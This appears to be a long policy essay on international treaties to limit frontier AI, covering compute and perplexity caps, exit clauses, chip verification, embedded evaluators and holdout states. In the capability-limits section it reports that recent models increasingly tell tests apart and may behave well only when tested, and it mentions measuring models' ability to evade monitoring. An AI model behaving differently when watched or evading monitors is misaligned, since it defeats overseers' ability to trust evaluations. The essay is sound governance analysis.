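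*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, provides more detailed data, giving the perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every word (strictly, for every word or piece of a word), then averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities to get the log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one quarter would have a log-perplexity of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were always guessing among four equally likely words.

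METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself went from falling about 2 percent a year to about 14 percent.

It is unclear how long this will last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong commenter gw thinks that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that a backlog of improvements then arrived at once. If so, it is fairer to include those two years when averaging the fall, which gives about 0.06 a year, less than three times the old rate. General measures of capability also show no matching break. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet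 mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

OpenAI's record cannot replace the assumed factor of three, because Pachocki's chart does not show how much computation each model used. So three is still usable in a worked example, but a negotiator should plan for a higher factor.

Negotiators could also set the initial cap too high by overestimating how much compute frontier models need. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. The example cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in *Keep the Future Human* would not have stopped any of them.

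Improvements made after pretraining are another problem. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that AI would improve through bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer when answering. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* adds that the same number of FLOP can produce models of very different ability, depending on the kind of training. Parties could set a lower limit for later training, as the MIRI draft does, but a limit on training does not cover the computation that a finished model uses to reason.

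A compute cap can still be useful. Developers made their past improvements while their largest runs kept growing, and testing new methods also takes computation, so a cap would probably slow the improvements that weaken it.

### Limits on what models can do

An agreement could instead directly forbid AI systems with certain abilities. Finke's examples are copying themselves without help, doing a large fraction of today's cognitive work, and carrying out cyberattacks at a certain level. A limit like this might never need lifting, because it applies to the danger itself rather than a stand-in for it. But nobody has yet specified levels of ability in a way that holds up when a developer tries to get around them. Countries may also disagree about which abilities are too valuable to give up.

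Some measures of general ability already exist, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. But the title of a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Models may also recognise tests of their behaviour and behave well only during them, which would make a good result weak evidence for lifting a limit. In METR's *Notes* (2026), Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

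Scores can also overstate ability. METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing code that recent AI agents wrote for one standard test. A limit based on that score could restrict a model that is less useful than it looks.

### The dispute over perplexity

Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models to an agreed standard. He says that most of what AI can do comes from a predictor trained on a very large body of data, and that other techniques mostly make use of it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes him as saying that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on at full speed "for much longer".

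A perplexity limit improves on a compute cap because it would also cover gains from better training methods. A model that predicts text better gets a lower perplexity score, however little computation its training used. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around", according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

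Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) sets them out:

1. **It misses later training.** After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
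2. **Developers could game it.** A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost.
3. **It would push companies towards reinforcement learning.** Kaplan thinks this carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

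According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also raised the problem that companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

OpenAI's record supports the first objection. Mowshowitz points out that it shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025, apart from GPT-4.5. Similarly, Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's index, largely because of reinforcement learning.

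Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz notes that scores depend on the training data and on how each model splits text into pieces. OpenAI tested its models on its own private code, which rivals cannot use. A shared test would need text that no developer had seen, since a developer could train on any text it had. Mowshowitz would accept comparisons within each company's own models at first. These could show whether a company's progress was speeding up, but they would not support a common limit.

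Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than it may seem, since Pachocki never proposed using loss alone. Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one, but they would give companies more to argue about unless the agreement said what happens when a model exceeds one limit and not another.

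### Red lines

A red line is a use or behaviour that parties forbid outright, however capable the model is. The promise by Xi and Biden to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons was one, and Amodei has proposed another, against using AI to make biological weapons. Red lines continue to apply as training methods improve. Most countries would also give up very little by accepting them, since a company in India or Brazil could go on building better models.

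The Biological Weapons Convention suggests that red lines might last even without lasting confidence that everyone is keeping them. It has 189 parties, and none has withdrawn since it opened in 1972. But it has no inspectors. The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of breaking it, Russia accuses the United States, and Boris Yeltsin admitted a violation when he was president of Russia.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can check for forbidden uses, but nobody can do this reliably once the weights are public. Red lines also do little to prevent loss of control, because no government would choose to lose control of a model, with or without a promise. Red lines are still worth agreeing on, but someone whose main fear is superintelligence will also want a limit on building it.

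### Limiting the automation of AI research

If the main fear is that AI will rapidly improve itself, the parties could limit how much AI contributes to AI research. Amodei proposes doing this with a waiting period. Others would limit the computation that companies use to improve their models, which requires a definition of improvement.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition of the work that a limit should cover. They want a definition that experts would apply in much the same way, and they want a cut in the computation for the activities it covers to slow progress substantially, even if companies relabelled their work. Counting everything an AI company does would meet these conditions, but it would also leave less computation for safety research and outside users. So they would exclude some safety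 research and some services for outside users, and count anything doubtful as a capabilities activity.

These agreements would mostly ignore activities that use little computation. This is sensible when auditors have limited time, but a better training method may begin as an idea that takes almost no computation to develop, and AI is getting better at coming up with such ideas. The risk is smaller because a company usually has to test an idea on many chips before relying on it.

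Outsiders can count very little of this. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has published a figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, but outsiders cannot easily check it. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but Brinsa complains that the public version of its assessment left out most of the evidence.

The unit of measurement matters too. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, but code is only part of research. Thomas Kwa of METR infers from the same figure that AI makes an individual researcher more than twice as productive. Whether the company had broken a limit of "five times" would depend on which number the agreement used. Even a good definition would probably need revising every year or so, because a company that hands over more of its research to AI will have fewer human workdays to compare with.

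Parties would probably combine limits. A compute cap could be the main rule because outsiders can check it best. Capability tests could show when the cap had become too loose, and waiting periods could slow companies that stayed within the cap but used AI to improve their methods.

### How eight earlier treaties end

Any of these limits may become unnecessary, or harmful if it blocks AI that would be safe. Finke's study is about how an agreement should handle this. It surveys eight treaties on weapons and the environment, counting the ozone convention and its protocol as one.

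| Treaty | Term | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years at least | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and it ended in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No end date | Three months | Nobody has left |
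| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | No end date | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Vienna Convention on ozone (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) | No end date | One year, after the first four | Nobody has left |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (1991) | 15 years | Six months | Later treaties replaced it, and the last has expired |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | One year, after the first three | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |
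| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | No end date | One year | Nobody has left, but no nuclear-armed state has joined |

(Finke gives six months' notice for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X sets three.)

None of the eight agreements specifies a finding that would show it had achieved its purpose and could end. Their exit terms mainly cover a state that wants to leave early. That omission makes sense for biological weapons, which nobody expects to become safe. It would be a serious gap in an agreement on AI, since most people who want to limit AI hope to have its benefits eventually.

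The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the most worrying precedent. It limited present and future American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, so both countries gave up a possible military advantage. When President Bush withdrew, he cited the danger of missiles from terrorists and "rogue" states, none of which had signed. A limit between two powers can fail because of what outsiders do, even if both powers have kept it.

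### When to lift the limit

Finke calls an agreed event or finding that allows a limit to be raised or ended a relaxation condition. With a compute cap, meeting one would raise the cap by a step, and a high enough cap would amount to ending the agreement. Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- **Accuracy** is whether meeting the condition would really show that the danger had fallen, even if companies were trying to meet it cheaply.
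- **Verifiability** is whether everyone could tell that the condition had been met.
- **Preservation of sovereignty** is whether states would keep enough freedom to change their minds.
- **Precedent** is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

For an agreement between the NATO states and China, Finke puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The table gives the study's ratings.

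| Possible condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limit stays | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
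| Conditions that parties agree on later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Among the possible conditions for lifting a limit, only progress in preparedness scores high on accuracy, but nobody knows how to define it. Parties could ask a council of experts whether AI had become safe enough, though a government might weigh unemployment or extinction differently from the council and resent being overruled. They could instead give researchers a list of problems to solve, such as completely explaining a model's outputs or proving that the model cannot do certain things.

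A practical test of safeguards is easier to define, but it can mislead. Finke describes one in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A condition based on the first test would have lifted the limit too early.

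Lifting the limit only after a period without serious incidents has a similar weakness. One database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious people. A quiet year with today's models would be little evidence that stronger ones are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. If lifting the limit required a single global project, any country essential to that project could keep the limit forever by refusing to join.

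Finke recommends a limit that would take effect immediately and last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. Those conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the parties themselves would have to accept them. If the parties had not agreed after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

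This is a reasonable response to ignorance. It follows the two steps of the ozone agreements, but with a limit in force from the first step. But a fixed compute cap would lose nearly all its effect in five years if training efficiency kept tripling every year. The parties would need to lower the cap on a schedule or restrict research as well.

They would also have to decide what happens if they disagree in year five. If the limit then ends, a government that wants to race can get its way by refusing every proposed condition. A government that benefits from the limit can do the same if the limit continues. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of parties decide for everyone, which would avoid a deadlock but give that group much of the power.

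### Leaving early

Finke's four-month notice period applies to withdrawal after extraordinary events, such as an outsider starting to build a frontier data centre. One company finished such a facility in around four months, though the fastest planned build at gigawatt scale takes 12 months. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, since about 72 percent of 86 agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods.

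A government that fears being trapped will sign more readily if it can leave on four months' notice, but its rivals can then rely on its restraint for only four months at a time. They would also get less than four months of useful warning, because a compute cap need not stop anyone from building data centres. A party could have everything ready and start training on the day its notice expired.

If China left and American companies resumed training at the same time, an American lead of six to nine months would survive. China has no such lead to protect it if the United States leaves, so Beijing would probably want a longer notice period or some limit on preparations. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Under the general law of treaties, a party usually cannot leave a treaty without such a clause, unless the parties meant to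 allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies that they did.

North Korea's case shows that a withdrawal clause does not settle every dispute. North Korea gave notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, changed its mind before the notice period ended, and withdrew again in 2003. Several governments, including the United States, still do not recognise that withdrawal. An AI agreement would need to specify who decides whether an event is extraordinary, or the parties could spend the four months arguing about it.

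A limit that never ends and that nobody can leave would be the most reliable promise, but Pakistan or India could see it as a permanent ranking. A fixed end date would help somewhat, but not very much if two governments chose the date and their companies already owned most of the chips, because those companies would be the first to use the higher limit. A published safety standard that a model from any country could meet would be easier to accept, since a latecomer would at least know what it had to do.

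## How compliance could be checked

Governments that agreed to limit frontier AI would want to know where each other's advanced chips are, what those chips are being used for, and whether anyone is doing forbidden research. The chips are the easiest to check, because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make them. Their use is harder to check, because training a new model and running an old one use the same simple arithmetic. Research is the hardest to check, because it may require only a few people with a good idea and some ordinary computers.

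*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to catch a government that would spend billions of dollars on a secret AI project and perhaps billions more on fooling inspectors. Scher and Thiergart think that checking many kinds of agreement is probably feasible even at short notice, although most of the methods they review still need years of development. A government that lets foreign inspectors into its data centres can do without most of the devices still being developed, but one that wants to protect its secrets may have to wait for them.

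### Finding the chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares AI chips with the equipment and materials that nuclear suppliers control. Each of those nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, but many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three. Fewer than 20 factories produce the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count new chips at the factory and track them to their data centres.

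Older chips are harder to track because millions already exist and nobody seems to have kept a central record of them. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues propose that governments find them by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence, and inspections of suspicious sites. Each country would then keep a registry of its chips. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips against the registry, and cameras and guarded gates would show whether any chips left. These measures would reveal how much computing power a country has and where it is, which its armed forces might prefer to hide, but would reveal nothing about its models.

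A missing chip is hard to find because it gives off no radiation and looks like any other computer from a distance. Satellite images of a data centre are unlikely to show whether it holds AI chips or ordinary ones. Scher and Thiergart think searching for secret data centres might work if only sites with more than about 50,000 AI chips mattered, but the MIRI draft is concerned with groups of more than 16.

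Servers could also estimate a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places can narrow this down. The method reveals only a rough location and requires no visits, but the chip has to prove its identity with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect that key from a capable government. They estimated that a working system would take two to four years.

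China may not want such a system. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market, after American politicians proposed location tracking. Nvidia denied that there were any. Chinese officials could easily see a tracking device meant for verification as a tool for espionage, so Chinese and American engineers would probably have to design and test it together.

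### Telling what the chips are doing

The most direct way to learn what a data centre is doing is to read the code it runs. Inspectors could do this now, but they would see a company's training methods and perhaps its model weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Most other methods are designed to give inspectors the same answer while showing them less.

One promising method is to restrict the connections between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the model, while a chip answering questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into small groups of chips, perhaps 128 in each, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not combine efficiently for a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not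 the code, and existing equipment would probably be enough.

This restriction works better for a high compute cap than for a low one. At half its top speed, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a group of 128 would reach the MIRI cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on its own in about three months. Enforcing that cap would require smaller groups or another check by inspectors. The restriction also makes it harder to serve images and video, and it would become less effective if developers learned to train with less communication.

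Inspectors could instead read the code once, while the chips are doing approved work, and record the chips' power use. After that, they would monitor only power use and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed.

A developer that declares a training run can prove what it did by saving copies of the model during training. Inspectors pick stretches of the training at random, repeat them, and check whether each saved copy leads to the next. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the stretches, 30 random checks would catch at least one about 96 percent of the time. These checks need far less computation than the original run, but they have to take place in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code, and nobody has built one.

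These checks cover only the work a developer declares. To rule out a secret run, inspectors have to account for all the chips' computing time and show that too little is left for one. Belfield describes how an auditor could gather some of this information by sending puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with undeclared work, but the auditor can't tell what that work is.

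The share of chip time that an operator must account for depends heavily on the cap. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, or 4 percent of a month, so its operator would have to account for at least 96 percent of the chips' time every month. Over a whole year, the figure would be 99.7 percent. With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same chips would need about three years to break the rule, and inspectors would barely need to monitor them. A low cap therefore gives more protection in principle but is much harder to check. Operators' accounts may also be too imprecise for checking a low cap, since chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In one example from Scher and Thiergart, a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP actually used 50 percent more, and the difference is five times the MIRI cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

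The most ambitious idea is to put a small secure computer beside each AI chip, inside a box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The computer could log what the chip does or block forbidden work, and an international body could update the computer's rules. Inspectors might not need to know where the chip was. But each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a weakness in the design.

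The table lists the main methods. The times are Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 estimates of the work still needed, so they get shorter only as that work is done.

| Method | What it shows | What it reveals | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns the chips and where they are | The size of a country's computing power | Under a year |
| Counting chips on site | That declared chips are present | The inside of a data centre | Under a year |
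| Guarded gates | That chips are not leaving | Deliveries and removals | Under two years |
| Location signals | Roughly where each chip is | Little else | Two to four years |
| Slow connections | That groups of chips cannot train together | The cabling | Under a year |
| Power patterns | That chips are still doing approved work | Code, during the first check | Under two years |
| Repeating parts of a run | That a declared run took place as described | Code and weights, if the trusted site leaks | One to five years |
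| Secure computer beside the chip | What the chip is doing | Very little, if it is secure | Two to five years |
| Satellite images | New data centres and power supplies | What is visible from above | Under a year |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost anything an insider knows | Possibly unrelated secrets | No estimate, but long precedent |

No single method has to be perfect. If three independent checks each had a 50 percent chance of catching a cheat, together they would catch one 88 percent of the time, which is above the 78 percent needed in the earlier game when the prize was moderately large. Real checks are unlikely to be fully independent, because a government that can fool one set of inspectors is probably good at fooling others. Scher and Thiergart want checks strict enough to make a forbidden run take at least 100 times as long, so that a three-month run would take at least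 25 years.

### What inspectors could see under START

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear missiles, since each wanted to count the other's weapons without showing how its own worked. START, signed in 1991, provided for a dozen kinds of inspection. It also allowed American inspectors to be stationed outside the missile factory at Votkinsk to check what came through the gates. Scher and Thiergart use this arrangement as one of their models for monitoring data centres.

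New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed each country 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose a missile to check. The hosts then opened that missile with its warheads covered, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections under the treaty.

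Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, although it said it would respect the limits. American officials later reported that they could not tell whether Russia had stayed under the warhead limit throughout 2024. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

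New START shows that rivals can let each other's officers inspect their most sensitive bases for years, which makes data-centre inspections more plausible. But 18 visits a year suit missiles because they take years to build, while a data centre that could break a low cap in 28 hours would need constant monitoring. An AI agreement should also fix in advance how long checks may stop before the other side is free to act, since they could be interrupted, as New START's were, for reasons unrelated to what is being inspected.

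### Forbidden research and the Soviet germ programme

If an agreement bans certain research, counting chips helps detect only the research that needs many of them. Inspectors might notice a company testing a new training method at scale, but for the earlier stages they would depend mostly on people. Scher and Thiergart think governments could keep track of the relatively few experts who matter. They also expect interviews and whistleblower protection to work well, because insiders can reveal things that cameras would miss.

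Whistleblowers are a better safeguard against large projects than small ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each person in a secret project has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year. A project with 200 people would have an 87 percent chance of being exposed that year, but one with ten people would have only about a 10 percent chance.

The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that even these figures may be much too optimistic for a police state. The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 without inspections. It nonetheless built an enormous secret programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, which officially made medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, put its staff at more than 30,000.

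Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989, was the first senior Biopreparat scientist to escape and tell the West about it. If each of its 30,000 employees had had a 1 in 10,000 chance of defecting each year, about three would have defected every year. Fear, secrecy and closed borders evidently kept the real chance far lower. Many of the staff also knew only their own part of the work.

Outside evidence did not settle the matter either. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible for years. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts kept them out of some areas and denied that the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons, but the visitors left convinced that it was.

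The lack of inspections also hurt the side that kept its word. The United States had ended its own biological weapons programme in 1969, but Alibek later wrote that he had assumed it was continuing in secret. A country that intends to comply with an AI agreement therefore has a selfish reason to invite inspectors, because otherwise its rival may cheat in the belief that everyone does.

Inspections might not have caught the Soviet biological weapons programme early, because a laboratory can make vaccines or weapons with much the same equipment. Similarly, the same chips can run an old AI model or train a new one. AI research is even harder to check, because it may not need a building that looks suspicious. A ban on research would probably deter big organised efforts in countries where people can speak freely, but it would leave much doubt about everyone else.

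### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have begun to try the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September. These evaluators work inside the company, where they can observe a model during its development and talk to staff. To deceive them, a company would have to hide things from people who use its internal tools every day.

METR had already tried a shorter version with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the danger that AI agents working inside the companies might go rogue. METR could report that, apart from exceptions it marked, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

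Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, or settled who should pay them.

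In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity group, as an evaluator, and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Six METR employees got company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators.

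The first big result appeared on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence from the public version, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could at least say where a redaction mattered. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

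Even with so much access, METR could not measure the speed-up precisely. Most of the team settled on about twice the earlier pace, but 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. If an agreement had forbidden any company to more than double its earlier pace, the evaluators could not have said whether Anthropic had broken it.

A similar disagreement has already happened. In August, the public version of Anthropic's risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research by less than a factor of two, while the private version said it was plausible that the factor was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said that those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would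 not have known how close the judgment was, so METR's evaluators were clearly useful, even though they could not make Anthropic accept their reading.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot take away, and ties to the industry that would be too close for a financial auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to dismiss its findings, since METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic and told readers how much was missing.

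In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks companies' claims about safety are mostly too vague for anyone to verify. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She wants evaluators to investigate like scientists and publish as much evidence as they can, so that others can judge the evaluators too. A treaty could make the evaluators' job easier by replacing claims like "our models are safe" with claims about things they can count.

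### Why a rival government might not believe them

If METR certified that Anthropic had kept to an agreed limit, a Chinese official would have to rely on the word of an American nonprofit, and Anthropic could have removed parts of its report. Anthropic's head, Amodei, has written that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A government body would not help much. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, but Beijing has no more reason to trust a board that Trump sets up than it has to trust METR. Washington would be at least as suspicious of a Chinese evaluator inside DeepSeek, who would have to obey the Chinese government.

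The United States and China could exchange evaluators, but Anthropic's redactions show how hard that would be. The company withheld evidence from the public because it might speed up other developers, and a Chinese evaluator working at Anthropic could easily pass that evidence to those developers.

As with the covered warheads, an agreement could get round this by letting foreign inspectors answer only a narrow question. They can confirm that a training run stayed below a certain number of FLOP without learning why the resulting model is so good. But they cannot easily judge how much AI is speeding up research without seeing the experiments, the internal models and the staff's own estimates. So domestic evaluators may be able to check a limit on research automation fairly well, while foreign ones can hardly check it at all.

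Tests of a model's abilities fall in between. Some chips can already run code in a sealed area, where a foreign tester could examine a model without copying it and confirm that it is the same model the company uses. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would keep out a determined government, and even a secure test can miss abilities if its questions are poor.

Another proposal is to have an AI system that both sides trust inspect secret material and report only whether a party has complied. This would be very useful if it worked, but governments would have to rely on an AI to check compliance with an agreement they made partly because nobody can be sure what an AI will do.

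### What countries outside the checks can see

If the United States and China inspected each other, everyone else would learn only the findings the two chose to share. Brazil or Kenya could buy satellite images of a new data centre and read METR's reports, but could not tell from either whether the chips inside were training a forbidden model. The START treaties worked much like this. Under New START, Washington regularly published both sides' warhead totals, while the detailed data and the inspectors' reports stayed confidential.

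That was tolerable partly because each superpower had good reason to complain if the other cheated. The same might be true for AI, but a government that discovers a violation may also keep quiet to protect a spy or to get something in return. The two governments might even agree privately to loosen the limit. The MIRI draft leaves this possibility open because it relies heavily on separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance.

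Publishing the inspection results would be an easy improvement. After each round, the parties could report how many sites the inspectors had visited, whether the chips matched the registry and which disputes remained. They would have good reason to withhold exact locations, since attackers could use a public list of AI data centres to choose targets.

Published results still come from the two governments being checked. Outsiders would have more reason to trust them if inspectors from other countries took part, or if an outside body did the counting, as Belfield proposes with an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. This might help the superpowers too, because they may find it easier to accept a neutral inspector in a sensitive data centre than one from their main rival. But each additional inspector could leak secrets, so it would make sense to let outsiders count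 chips first and give them access to code only when the more secure methods are ready.

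## What to do about capable states and companies that stay out

Inspectors can check only the countries that let them in. A state or company that never joins an agreement breaks no promise by racing, and it gains more from racing as more of its rivals stop. Suppose six equally capable developers are competing for a prize worth 12 units. Each has a one-in-six chance of winning, so its expected gain is 2 units. If the other five accept a limit, the sixth can expect all 12, six times as much.

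A holdout can also do harm without getting near the frontier. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which proposed the halt treaty, notes that a party could secretly move its research to a country outside the agreement. Researchers who dislike the limits could emigrate, and even a handful would matter because so few people can advance frontier AI. Companies that avoid the cost of compliance could undercut those that bear it, and the undercut companies would then lobby their own governments not to join. The parties also have to pay to monitor outsiders, and the cost to each is highest at the start, when there are few parties and many outsiders.

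### How long a holdout would need

China is the most capable potential holdout, and it is short of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Nvidia's output for the year will equal about 23 million H100s. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which keeps a chip supplied with data. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

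Satellite images also show the gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used them to study Horinger, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They used the rooftop cooling equipment to work out how much power the computers could draw, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were installed. They estimated Horinger's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The 81,000 figure is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Of the other Chinese sites Epoch AI examined, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

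The world's largest site had about 80,000 H100s in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so Huawei's Horinger site is roughly two years behind. The gap is growing, because the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since then. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects only 141,000 H100s at Horinger in early 2028, partly because buildings there have taken about two years to go from shell to full operation.

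Chinese models nevertheless trail American ones by only six to nine months. One reason is that a single training run needs far fewer chips than the largest sites hold. At half their top speed, Horinger's chips would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less computation than that to train. Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries, and Anthropic accuses them of catching up through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). If American companies stopped and China did not, a shortage of chips would slow Chinese research, but probably not enough to make catching up take years.

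A cap could even make it easier for countries outside the agreement to catch up. A country that is slow to build data centres falls behind while the leaders keep growing, but it can eventually match them if they stop at a fixed limit.

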